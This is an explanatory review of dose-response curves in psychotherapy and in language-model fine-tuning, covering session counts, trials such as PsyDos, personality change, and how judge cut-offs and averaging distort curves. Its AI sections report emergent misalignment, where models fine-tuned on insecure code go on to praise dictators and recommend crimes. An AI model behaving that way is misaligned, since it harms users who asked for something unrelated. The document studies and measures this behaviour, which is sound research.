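# Dose-response in human behavior-change interventions and in language-model fine-tuning

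## What dose and spillover mean, and how the curves are drawn

A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the amount of whatever produces it. Pharmacologists draw such curves for drugs, and in 1986 Howard and colleagues applied the idea to psychotherapy by treating one session as the equivalent of one unit of medication. Payne, Stringer and colleagues (2025) still use that definition in *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*. Similar questions about dose and effect now come up for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers often train a finished model further on a small, chosen dataset, and the model's behavior sometimes changes well beyond the subject of that dataset.

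Dose is the amount of an intervention that a person or a model receives. It is measured in sessions, weeks or hours for people, and in examples, training steps, passes over the data or size of the update for models. The target effect is the change in what the intervention directly trains or treats. Spillover is change in other traits or behaviors, whether or not anyone hoped for it.

*Effectiveness of a manual dexterity training program to improve executive functioning*, a small trial with preschool children, shows both effects in people. The target effect appeared on one dexterity test, where 11 of the 20 children who trained improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 5 of the 25 who did not train. Spillover appeared in visuospatial working memory, the ability to hold and handle images in mind, where 4 of the 20 improved, compared with 1 of the 25. The researchers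 hoped for this improvement, but it counts as spillover because the children practised with their hands. The evidence for it is also very weak, since it rests on four children against one. If a developer trains a language model to write computer code with security holes, more insecure code is the target effect, and it is spillover if the model also starts to recommend crimes to people who asked about something unrelated.

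### Four shapes

On a linear curve every unit of dose adds the same amount. With diminishing returns each further unit still adds something, but less than the one before. Payne and colleagues describe a model of this kind that Lutz, Martinovich and Howard published in 1999, which in words runs:

outcome after S sessions = starting level + rate × log(S) + error

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the dose brings the same gain, so going from session 8 to session 16 helps a patient as much as going from session 1 to session 2. Howard and colleagues' original session curve has this shape.

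A threshold is a dose below which researchers detect no effect and above which the effect rises quickly. A plateau is a range of doses where more dose adds little or nothing, and saturation is the flattening that leads to it. An S-shaped curve has both, with the threshold at low doses and the plateau at high doses.

With only a few doses, the shapes are hard to tell apart. A straight line fits any two points. A logarithmic curve never stops rising, but it gains only about a seventh as much between sessions 20 and 30 as between sessions 1 and 20, which will look like a plateau in noisy data.

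Who sets the dose also matters. In ordinary clinics, patients leave when they feel better or give up, so those who attend many sessions may do so because they improve slowly. Most research on therapy dose relies on records of routine care, and Payne and colleagues point out that without a comparison group, such records cannot show that extra sessions cause extra improvement. Researchers who train models avoid this problem because they choose the dose and can start again from the same model each time, but they have difficulty defining the unit of dose.

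### Measuring the dose of a model

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes how to change the weights so that the answers in the batch become more probable, and makes one small change. That is a step. One full pass over the dataset is an epoch. Hence:

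steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

rounded up if the last batch is incomplete. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained a range of models for one epoch on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128. The division gives 42.2, so each run took 43 steps, with only 24 examples left over for the last. By step 8 a model had used 8 × 128 = 1,024 examples, or 19% of the data.

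In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used 6,000 examples in batches of 16, for 375 steps. A model had therefore seen 128 examples by step 8 and 1,024 by step 64. Without the batch size, a reader told that an effect appeared at step 8 can't tell how many examples the model had seen.

Steps also differ in length. The learning rate scales how far the weights move at each step, so its sum over all steps roughly measures total movement. In Nadaf's recipe, the rate rises to 0.00001 over five steps and then falls linearly. If it falls to zero, the sum is about 0.0019, half of what 375 steps at the full rate would give, and three quarters of the movement happens in the first half of the run. Because the late steps are shorter, a curve plotted against steps will tend to flatten toward the end even if behavior changes in proportion to movement.

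The measure is rough because successive steps can undo each other. Many of these experiments also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, whose contribution is multiplied by a scaling factor. Two runs with the same learning rate can therefore have different doses if their scaling factors differ. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, set the factor at 256 in one configuration and 64 in another.

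### The insecure-code experiment

Most research on spillover in models goes back to a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes. The models learned to write such code. According to Nadaf, they also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful or deceptive behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

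In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the surrounding request presented it as teaching material. Exposure to faulty code therefore cannot fully explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming.

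Researchers usually report a misalignment rate, the share of a model's answers to unrelated questions that a judge scores as misaligned. Betley and colleagues found a rate of about 20% on 8 selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the 8 were chosen after the fact because they brought out interesting behavior. The dose was the same for both sets, so the choice of questions alone changed the height of the point on the curve by more than a factor of three.

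When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with the 8 questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after secure code. The effect varied by question. The average alignment score was 32 points out of 100 lower after insecure code than after secure code on the question about the model's own wish, but 2 points lower on a message from someone who has had enough of her husband. Nadaf, working with the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, did not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the educational version. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version.

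### Two rules for counting

All of these rates depend on a cut-off. Usually a second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if alignment is below 30 and coherence is at least 50. The coherence minimum keeps garbled text from being counted as misaligned. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead requires coherence above 50. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) drops refusals, stray code and answers with coherence below 50 before computing any percentage, which also shrinks the denominator.

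Therapy researchers have counted how many patients cross a threshold for much longer. *Approaches to denote treatment outcome* argues for such rules because a given drop in a questionnaire score does not by itself show whether the patient has recovered. The most widely used rule is Jacobson and Truax's two-part criterion of clinically significant change.

The change must be reliable. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility of the Clinical Outcomes in Routine* tests this by dividing the patient's change by the standard error of the difference, which is the spread that change scores would have if nobody had really changed. The result must be above 1.96. For a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √(1 − 0.84) = 4, and the standard error of the difference is 4 × √2 = 5.7. A patient's score therefore has to move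 by more than 11 points, so a 10-point improvement is counted as no change.

The patient must also cross from the dysfunctional range into the functional one, and researchers choose where the border lies. *A waitlist-controlled trial of group cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and anxiety* uses the midpoint between the averages of the clinical and general populations. *Cognitive behavior therapy in the treatment of panic disorder* bases the border on its own patients' scores before therapy and a distance of two standard deviations.

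Patients who pass both tests count as "recovered". The other labels are used less consistently. *Validity of clinically significant change classifications yielded by Jacobson-Truax and Hageman-Arrindell methods* uses "improved" for patients who changed reliably but did not cross the border, while the waitlist trial uses it for patients who crossed the border but did not change reliably.

### How a cut-off makes a slope look like a threshold

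Suppose a model's alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the cut-off is 30. Each added unit of dose lowers the mean by 10 points, so the underlying change is linear.

| Mean alignment score | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 90 | almost 0 |
| 80 | 0.04% |
| 70 | 0.4% |
| 60 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 40 | 25% |

Rao and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 8 questions, 400 in all. A fall in the mean from 90 to 60 would produce about nine misaligned answers, and a fall from 60 to 40 about ninety more. A researcher who saw only the counts would report that little happened for three doses and that misalignment then rose sharply. If the mean keeps falling to 30, 20 and 10, the share of misaligned answers rises to 50%, 75% and 91%, so the same steady decline also produces something like a plateau (though a bell curve fits badly that close to the end of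 the scale). The same arithmetic applies to patients who improve steadily toward the border of the functional range.

Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about model abilities that seemed to appear abruptly. Rao and colleagues restate it for emergent misalignment and think the problem is hard to avoid, because alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure that researchers could switch to.

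In at least one case, gradual change seems to have gone undetected below the cut-off. In a LessWrong post on emergent misalignment evident in activations at low doses, a researcher mixed different shares of bad medical advice into the training data and compared the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. With 5% bad advice, the activations had already moved 28% of the way from those of a model trained on good advice to those of a model trained only on bad advice. With 10%, they had moved 45% of the way. Behavioral tests did not catch the change at these low doses. Since a shift in activations is not itself harmful behavior, the tests may have missed some harmful behavior or there may have been none to detect.

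Schreiber and Goldstein checked whether their fine-tuning results depended on counting answers below a cut-off. They classified 23 training runs once by the share of such answers and once by mean score, and the two methods agreed on all 23. This is good evidence that the cut-off did not create the effect. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because two measures can agree on whether a model has changed but differ on when.

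Nadaf instead leaves the judge out of the main measurement. For each question, Nadaf takes two ready-made answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and subtracts the log probability the model assigns to the aligned answer from the one it assigns to the misaligned answer. The differences are then averaged over questions. The result is continuous and shows shifts far too small for a judge to detect. However, it measures only relative probability, and a model can assign a higher probability to the misaligned answer than to the aligned one without ever giving it.

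The coherence floor can also make a curve fall when the model has not recovered. Nadaf took a model with no fine-tuning and added a "persona" direction, a pattern of activations that he associates with reckless speakers, at increasing strength. The misalignment rate rose to 45.4%, then fell to 5.4% at the next dose because nearly all the answers had become gibberish and no longer counted as misaligned. Of the answers that were still coherent, 87.4% were misaligned.

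### How averaging hides a jump

Averages distort in the opposite direction, by making sudden changes look gradual. Suppose 100 patients each start at 30 points on a symptom scale and drop to 10 in a single session, with no change before or after. If ten patients drop at each session from the first to the tenth, the group's mean falls by 2 points a session, in a straight line that no individual patient follows. If instead a fifth of the patients who haven't yet improved drop at each session, the mean falls to 26, 22.8, 20.2 and so on, in a curve of diminishing returns.

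Session curves in therapy research are open to both distortions, because many of them plot the share of patients who have reached a threshold by a given session. Anderson and Lambert's 2001 method, which Payne and colleagues describe, uses survival analysis, with clinically significant improvement as the event instead of death. The resulting curve shows when patients reach that threshold, but not whether they improved gradually or suddenly.

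With models, the curves average over both training runs and questions. In two of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the same model, Qwen3-235B, became misaligned at different steps. If misalignment rose sharply in both, their average would rise more gradually than either. Nadaf found that none of the models he compared gave a misaligned answer to 3 of the 8 standard questions, while a single question dominated the count of misaligned answers for every model. A rate averaged over such a set may be smooth because it mixes different questions.

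### Does the usual judging overcount?

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticized the judging method in *Position*, where they scored the same answers several times under slightly different rules. For a model fine-tuned on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. Nadaf's data show how that can happen. His judge used only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five, and gave either a 20 or a 30 to more than four fifths of the answers from one misaligned model. The rate then mostly measures how often the judge gave a 20 rather than a 30, and the smooth bell curve in the worked example is a generous assumption.

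Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. This gave 32.71% for the legal model under either rule. The method doesn't work with every judge, such as Nadaf's judge, which writes its scores digit by digit, so an 85 would count as an 8.

The measured rate also depends on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini, the rate for another model rose from 3.72% to 8.02% on identical answers. They also object to the wording of the standard prompt, which tells the judge that the model under test might be harmful to humans. In a further test, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on harmless material. The misalignment rate was 5.9% after training on 5,000 examples of unpopular aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on 200 factual answers on scatological themes. Other researchers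 had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. Gupta and colleagues treat their figures as a baseline that any claim about harmful data should have to beat, and they leave open whether a general loss of safety training or of ability caused them.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post by students who fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, makes the most direct charge of overcounting. The students read the answers that the judge had flagged as misaligned and found that many did not show a general change for the worse. A model trained on fiction drifted into storytelling when asked a serious question, and a model trained on database queries answered in database code. The students distinguish bad behavior on the training topic itself, the training topic leaking into questions that leave room for it, and a general shift toward a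 misaligned character, and they would count only the last. When they described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore the first two, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

The size of the overcount depends on the data. When Nadaf excluded answers close to the training topic, the misalignment rate of a model trained on reckless financial advice fell from 33.7% to 22.6%. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports much less leakage of the training topic in a model trained on dangerous sports advice, where 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. The paper still acknowledges that the usual measure does not directly capture how broad the misalignment is.

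One of the original experimenters replied under the students' post. He thought that reporting 15% when the right figure is 5% hardly matters for whether emergent misalignment exists, but that such errors become crucial when researchers claim one model is more misaligned than another, because the difference might come entirely from leakage. A dose-response curve consists of such comparisons. If longer training makes a model bring up its training topic in more conversations, the curve will rise even if the model's general character doesn't change.

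The direction of a dose-response curve is probably more reliable than its height. Nadaf scored one set of 700 answers under three bookkeeping conventions and got rates of 45.4%, 50.4% and 58.3%. The slope of the dose-response line also varied, from 2.21 to 2.97, but it was clearly above zero under all three.

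## Number of therapy sessions and relief of the treated symptoms

People usually enter therapy with a particular complaint, and relief of that complaint is the target effect. The best-known estimate of how relief grows with the number of sessions comes from Howard, Kopta, Krause and Orlinsky, who in 1986 pooled data on 2,431 patients from 15 studies. About 50% of patients had measurably improved by session 8 and about 75% by session 26 (De Geest and Meganck, *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies*, 2019). Therapy researchers call this pattern of diminishing returns the dose-effect model.

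### The curve through sessions 8 and 26

Howard and colleagues used probit analysis, a method that toxicologists use to work out how much of a poison kills half of a group of insects. Insects differ in how much they tolerate, and the method assumes that the logarithms of their tolerances follow a bell curve. In therapy, the tolerance becomes the number of sessions a patient needs before counting as improved. The share of patients who have improved by session S is the part of the bell curve that lies below log S:

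share improved = Φ(a + b × log S)

Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x, and a and b are numbers that fit the curve to the data. Howard's two best-known results, that half of patients had improved by session 8 and three quarters by session 26, are enough to calculate a and b. Half of the area lies to the left of 0 and three quarters to the left of 0.674, so with natural logarithms b = 0.674 ÷ (ln 26 − ln 8) = 0.57, and a = −0.57 × ln 8 = −1.19.

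| Sessions | Share improved | Percentage points gained per session since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | |
| 2 | 21% | 9.7 |
| 4 | 35% | 6.6 |
| 8 | 50% | 3.9 |
| 16 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 26 | 75% | 1.0 |
| 52 | 86% | 0.4 |

This line is only an illustration. Howard and colleagues fitted their curve to many more data points, so the two may differ at sessions other than 8 and 26. The line is most doubtful at the start. Kadera, Lambert and Andrews (1996), in *How Much Therapy Is Really Enough*, cite earlier estimates that about 25% of patients improve after one session, twice the 12% in the table. A probit line through 25% at session 1 and 50% at session 8 would reach only 65% by session 26, so no single line fits the figures for sessions 1, 8 and 26. One likely reason is that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a line of this kind puts improvement at zero before therapy begins.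 Patients tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some would feel better a week later regardless of the session.

The slope also shows how much patients differ. On this line, the middle two thirds of patients need between 1.4 and 46 sessions, so the group figure of 8 is a poor guide for any one patient.

The number of sessions needed also depends on how improvement is defined. In *Patterns of symptomatic recovery in psychotherapy* (1994), Kopta, Howard and colleagues applied the same kind of model to 62 symptoms in 854 outpatients, measuring the effect as recovery from each symptom. A typical patient needed about a year of therapy for a 75% chance of recovery. Symptoms of chronic distress responded fastest on average, and symptoms rooted in the patient's character responded slowest.

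### Patients in ordinary clinics

Hansen, Lambert and Forman objected that Howard's estimates did not come from everyday practice. In *The psychotherapy dose-response effect and its implications for treatment delivery services* (2002), they report a general consensus that half of patients improve after 13 to 18 sessions. In carefully run trials, between 57.6% and 67.2% of patients improved in an average of 12.7 sessions. The line above gives 60% for that dose, which is within the trials' range. In routine care, patients in a national database of more than 6,000 attended fewer than five sessions on average. De Geest and Meganck report that only 20% of them improved, compared with the 39% that the line gives for five sessions.

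Part of this shortfall arises because patients attend different numbers of sessions. If half of the patients come once and the other half come nine times, the average is five sessions, but the line predicts that 32% improve, compared with 39% if everyone came five times. Early sessions add the most, so the extra sessions some patients attend don't make up for the ones others miss. A stricter definition of improvement may explain some of the rest. Hansen and colleagues concluded that clinics would have to set session limits well above 20 for more than half of patients to make a clinically significant gain.

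Current advice for depression is in the same range. Lam, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, recommend 12 to 16 sessions of a first-line therapy for most patients. The number comes from a convention that defines the optimal dose as the number of sessions by which at least half of patients respond. The curve need not change shape at that point. On the illustrative line, the gain per session falls smoothly from the beginning, and a limit of 16 sessions would leave about a third of patients unimproved. Lam and colleagues describe the relationship between sessions attended and improvement as unclear.

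Carey, Huddy and Griffiths (2019) argue in *To Mix or Not To Mix* that a trial in which 16 sessions work better than no treatment shows that 16 sessions can be enough, but not that patients need 16, because nobody in the trial received, say, 10. They think that clinicians and policy makers regularly mistake a sufficient number of sessions for a necessary one, and that patients wait longer for treatment as a result.

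*Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* (Forand, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,161 adults with symptoms of depression through up to 48 sessions of online therapy. Patients filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, before each session. A response was a drop of at least half in the score. In total, 67.9% of patients responded, and the median first response came at session 6. Of the first responses observed, 81.9% came by session 12 and 96% by session 24.

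The median of 6 sessions is easy to misread because it excludes the third of patients who never responded. Among all patients, about 34% had responded by session 6, 56% by session 12 and 65% by session 24. The line through Howard's two points gives 43%, 59% and 74% for the same sessions. The two sets of figures agree fairly well for data collected forty years apart with different measures, especially since the newer figures count patients who left early as failures.

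Counting first responses also produces a curve that can never fall. A patient whose score fluctuates will probably have a good week eventually, and the chance grows with the number of weeks. Although 68% of patients responded at least once, only 66% of those responders, or 45% of all patients, were still in response at their last session.

Forand and colleagues also estimated that a hypothetical patient with severe depression, chronic pain and several diagnoses had a 47% chance of responding within 12 sessions, compared with 81% for one in good health with milder symptoms. Among the 778 patients still in therapy after 24 sessions without a response, starting characteristics no longer helped predict outcomes. The only useful predictors were how severe the symptoms still were, how far they had fallen and how much they varied from week to week. Most of the researchers work for Two Chairs, the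 company that provided the therapy, and they warn that its patients drop out less than patients in other studies of routine care.

### Leaving when well enough

The main rival to the dose-effect model starts from the fact that patients in ordinary clinics help decide how many sessions they have. In *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression* (1996), Barkham, Rees and colleagues examined whether the curve flattens, using data from 212 depressed clients whom researchers had randomly assigned to 8 or 16 sessions. According to Payne and colleagues, the share of clients who improved rose in a straight line, and the strength of the relationship varied with the total number of sessions.

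This led to the good-enough level model, in which each patient improves at a roughly steady pace and leaves once they feel well enough. Patients who improve faster therefore have fewer sessions. So the number of sessions is partly a result of how quickly a patient improves, and only partly a cause of how much they improve.

Two invented patients illustrate how this affects an average. Both stop therapy after improving by 16 points. Anna improves by 4 points a session and leaves after session 4, while Ben improves by 1 point a session and leaves after session 16.

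| Session | Anna's improvement | Ben's improvement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 (leaves) | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 (leaves) | 16 |

Average improvement rises by 2.5 points a session at first and by half a point a session after Anna leaves. This looks like diminishing returns, although no session helped either patient less than the one before. If a clinic stopped all therapy at session 8 because the curve flattens, Ben would get only half of the improvement he could have had. If a researcher plots total improvement against total sessions, the line is flat, with 16 points at 4 sessions and 16 points at 16, and therapy appears to have no dose effect.

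Real data show both patterns. In 2009, Baldwin and colleagues found that patients at an American university counselling centre who attended fewer sessions improved faster than those who attended more. De Geest and Meganck report the resulting advice to treat the number of sessions in routine data as a marker of how fast a patient responds. In British services, patients who finished therapy as planned had similar recovery rates regardless of how many sessions they attended, up to 20.

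However, the good-enough level model does not easily explain the trial that inspired it. Clients in that trial did not choose between 8 and 16 sessions, so if they improved faster in the shorter therapy, it was not because fast improvers chose it. The time limit itself may have changed the therapy. De Geest and Meganck reviewed 28 studies of time limits and found signs that a fixed ending puts pressure on both client and therapist and that therapists become more directive. If so, one session of an 8-session therapy is not the same dose as one session of a 16-session therapy.

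Dropouts also make the relationship between sessions and improvement harder to interpret. Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, studied 4,034 patients with depression in the primary care service of one British city. Improvement on the PHQ-9 rose by around a point for each session attended up to 7 sessions, then levelled off at around 9 points. The mix of patients changed at the same point. Of the patients who dropped out, 87% had left before session 8, while 47% of those who completed therapy had finished by then. Dropping out was associated with about six points less improvement, so some of the rise up to session 7 may come from the falling share of dropouts. The levelling off afterwards is roughly what the good-enough level model predicts for people who complete therapy. Saxon and colleagues had only first and last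 scores, so they could not check this by following individual patients from session to session.

Self-selection can thus bias the curve in either direction, since dropouts make short therapies look less effective and patients who improve quickly make them look more effective. Feaster, Newman and Rice complained that dose research had confused the question of whether different patients need different amounts of therapy with the question of whether similar patients do better with more of it. Payne and colleagues judge that the evidence does not clearly favor either of the two models.

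### When researchers set the dose

A comparison group also controls for the passage of time. Twenty-six weekly sessions take half a year, and many people recover from depression in that time without therapy, so some of the improvement in any session curve would have happened anyway. Carey and colleagues cite a review of waiting lists and cohort studies that put remission from major depression at 53% within 12 months.

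Researchers can estimate the effect of a session from an ordinary trial in which patients attend as often as they like. They compare everyone offered therapy with everyone in the control group, and divide the difference in outcome by the difference in average attendance. If the offer lowers depression by 4 points and raises average attendance by 8 sessions, the estimated effect is half a point per session. Payne and colleagues favour methods of this kind, which use random assignment as an "instrument" for the dose. The estimate avoids bias from self-selection as long as the offer of therapy affects patients only through the sessions. But researchers have to specify the shape of the dose-response curve in advance, and the simple version assumes that every session has the same effect, so it can't reveal a plateau.

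Cuijpers and colleagues compared doses across trials in 2013 using meta-regression, which treats each trial as one data point and tests whether trials with a certain feature tend to find larger effects. They found that therapy for depression worked better with two sessions a week than with one, by d = 0.45 as reported in *Optimizing psychotherapy dosage for comorbid depression and personality disorders (PsyDos)* (Kool, Van and colleagues, 2018). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so 0.45 is a little under half of the usual spread between patients. But session frequency was not randomly assigned across trials, so trials with two sessions a week may have differed in other ways. When Ciharova and colleagues adjusted for study characteristics in a 2024 meta-analysis, the advantage of frequent sessions disappeared. Their trials averaged only 10.6 sessions,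 so the result may not apply to longer therapies.

Bruijniks and colleagues (2020) tested session frequency directly by randomly assigning depressed patients to begin cognitive behavioural therapy or interpersonal therapy with one or two sessions a week. Patients who started with two sessions a week dropped out less and improved faster and further by the end of treatment. The total number of sessions was the same at both frequencies, so it cannot explain the difference. Lam and colleagues also prefer two sessions a week and see little support for therapy less than once a week.

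### Twenty-five sessions against fifty

PsyDos, a Dutch trial, tested a larger difference in dose. It randomly assigned 246 outpatients with both depression and a personality disorder to 25 or 50 sessions within about a year (Kool, Van and colleagues, 2024, *Dosage effects of psychodynamic and schema therapy in people with comorbid depression*). The shorter course had 16 weekly sessions and then 9 sessions every two weeks. The longer one had 32 twice-weekly sessions and then 18 weekly ones. About half of each group received schema therapy, which combines cognitive behavioural techniques with work on emotional patterns from early life, and the rest received a supportive psychodynamic therapy. The trial found no difference between the two kinds of therapy, but it was too small to show that they work equally well.

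The patients began with an average of 33 points on the Beck Depression Inventory, which is in the severe range. After a year the 50-session group was 5.6 points lower than the 25-session group, or d = 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.88. Interviewers who did not know which course a patient had taken found a similar advantage in diagnoses:

| After treatment | 25 sessions | 50 sessions |
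|---|---|---|
| No longer depressed | 58% | 74% |
| No longer had a personality disorder | 56% | 74% |
| Had neither diagnosis | 40% | 63% |
| Still had both | 25% | 11% |

The 50-session group also improved more on questionnaires about self-control, identity, responsibility and relationships. Its average score on a scale of healthy functioning rose from 3.13 to 3.72, while the 25-session group's rose from 3.03 to 3.36. These changes in personality count as target effects because both therapies were meant to treat the personality problems along with the depression. But Kool and colleagues cannot rule out that patients scored better on the personality measures simply because they felt less depressed.

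The trial is good evidence that the 50-session course worked better over the year, but much weaker evidence about why. Those patients had more sessions, had them more often, and stayed in therapy longer (10.9 months on average, compared with 9.6). In a commentary, Mulder welcomed the trial because researchers have rarely tested the common assumption that more therapy is better, but he noted that a trial of this kind can answer only one specific question well.

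The two groups' results diverged only in the second half of treatment, just after the frequency of sessions had halved in both groups and the 25-session patients had begun coming once every two weeks. Kool and colleagues suggest that going from one session every two weeks to one a week may matter more than going from one a week to two. If so, 25 sessions at a steady weekly pace might have worked nearly as well as the more intensive treatment, but the trial had no such group. Alternatively, the benefit of the intensive start may take months to show in patients like these.

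PsyDos tested only two doses, so it also cannot show whether the dose-response curve bends. The line through Howard's points gives 74% improved at 25 sessions and 85% at 50, a gain of 11 percentage points. In PsyDos, remission from depression was 16 points higher with 50 sessions than with 25. A simple calculation from the numbers of patients gives an uncertainty range of roughly 3 to 30 points, so the result is consistent with diminishing returns but also with a much steeper rise. Kool and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit was tailing off and think the best dose could be higher than 50 sessions.

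Many patients sought more therapy than they had been randomly assigned, and after two years the groups meant to receive 25 and 50 sessions had averaged about 42 and 63. By then the groups no longer differed in depression, and patients who had taken more additional sessions had worse scores. Patients who are still unwell are the most likely to ask for more therapy, so this does not show that the extra sessions caused depression.

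Doubling the dose doesn't always help, even by the end of treatment. *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders* includes a trial in which McMain and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people with borderline personality disorder to 6 or 12 months of dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions. The trial found no evidence of a difference in symptoms, quality of life or everyday functioning. It was about as large as PsyDos, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain why the results differed. The two trials studied different patients and treatments. McMain and colleagues also compared two lengths of therapy, while PsyDos aimed to vary the number of sessions over the same length of time.

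Another Dutch trial, *A randomized controlled trial testing the effects of sequential treatment*, offered 16 more sessions over eight weeks to people with depression who had not responded to their first 16. It randomly assigned 163 patients to continue with the same therapist, change therapist, or change both therapist and method. All three groups improved modestly. This fits the idea that slow improvers need more sessions, but no group stopped at 16, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the extra therapy and how much from the passage of time.

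## Length of treatment and change in personality traits

Some researchers give patients a personality questionnaire before and after treatment for depression. Most such questionnaires cover the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe how people differ: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and neuroticism (the tendency toward anxiety, sadness and irritability). Some researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. Spillover is a change in something the treatment did not target, such as a patient treated for depression also becoming more orderly.

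*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) covers 207 studies that measured traits during an intervention, usually a clinical one such as psychotherapy or antidepressants. According to Healio (2017), the studies had 20,024 participants with an average age of 36. Traits changed by about d = 0.37 over an average of 24 weeks, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile of its original scores.

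Emotional stability changed most. In his own account of the work, Roberts describes the changes in extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness as small and says openness did not reliably change. In the University of Illinois' *Counseling, antidepressants change personality for the better, researchers find* (2017), he calls the gain in emotional stability dramatic by his field's standards. Jarrett (2017), in *A little discussed effect of therapy*, puts the gain at about half of what people typically gain over a lifetime.

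How much patients' personalities changed depended little on the kind of therapy, but it did depend on the problem being treated. Patients with anxiety disorders changed most, and those in treatment for substance use changed least. Even so, treatment for substance use seems to change more than substance use. Juchem, Bendau and colleagues (2024), in *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)*, reviewed 17 studies of such treatment and found mostly higher conscientiousness, more confidence in one's own abilities and lasting falls in neuroticism.

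### How soon traits change

Roberts estimates that most of the change came in the first month of therapy and that it levelled off after three months. Jarrett reports from the same analysis that about four weeks of treatment were enough for a meaningful change and that treatment beyond eight weeks was not associated with a larger one. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022), which Roberts co-wrote, puts the plateau at 8 to 10 weeks.

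In all these accounts, traits change early and then change little, but the plateau comes anywhere from two to three months into treatment. None of them establishes a threshold. If four weeks are enough, two might be too, and even if most change comes in the first month, returns could diminish from the first day. The speed of the change surprised Roberts more than anything else in the study, because no existing theory of personality predicted it.

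The evidence for the plateau is weaker than one might expect from 207 studies, because it comes from comparing studies of different lengths. These studies can also differ in their patients, treatments and questionnaires, like the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues compared by session frequency, and any of these differences can change the shape of the curve.

Suppose anxious patients gain 0.05 standard deviations of emotional stability every week, and patients in treatment for substance use gain 0.02. Suppose also that all the short studies treat anxiety for 8 weeks and all the long ones treat substance use for 20. The short studies find a change of 8 × 0.05 = 0.40, and the long ones find 20 × 0.02 = 0.40. A plot of change against length of treatment would be flat from week 8 to week 20, although both groups were still improving when treatment ended. The real studies surely overlap more than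 this, but in the meta-analysis anxious patients did change the most and patients in treatment for substance use the least.

Clinicians may also treat patients who improve slowly for longer, which would flatten the curve. The good-enough level model explains the flattening for symptoms in the same way. Weeks are also a crude measure of dose, because 12 weeks of treatment can mean 12 sessions, 24 sessions or a daily pill.

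Random assignment would remove the first two problems, but a trial would need almost 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.20 between two lengths of treatment. According to Roberts, the average study in the meta-analysis had 91 participants. PsyDos randomly assigned patients to 25 or 50 sessions, and the two groups' results diverged only in the second half of the year. That doesn't fit a general plateau at two or three months, but the therapies in PsyDos aimed directly at the patients' personality problems.

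### Do traits change, or do symptoms lift?

The early change could also be symptom relief that shows up on a trait questionnaire. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) uses extraversion as an example. Someone who becomes depressed sees fewer people and has less energy, so they score lower on extraversion. When the depression lifts, the score returns to its old level. A researcher who first tested this person at the start of therapy would record a gain in extraversion, even if the person is only as outgoing as before the illness.

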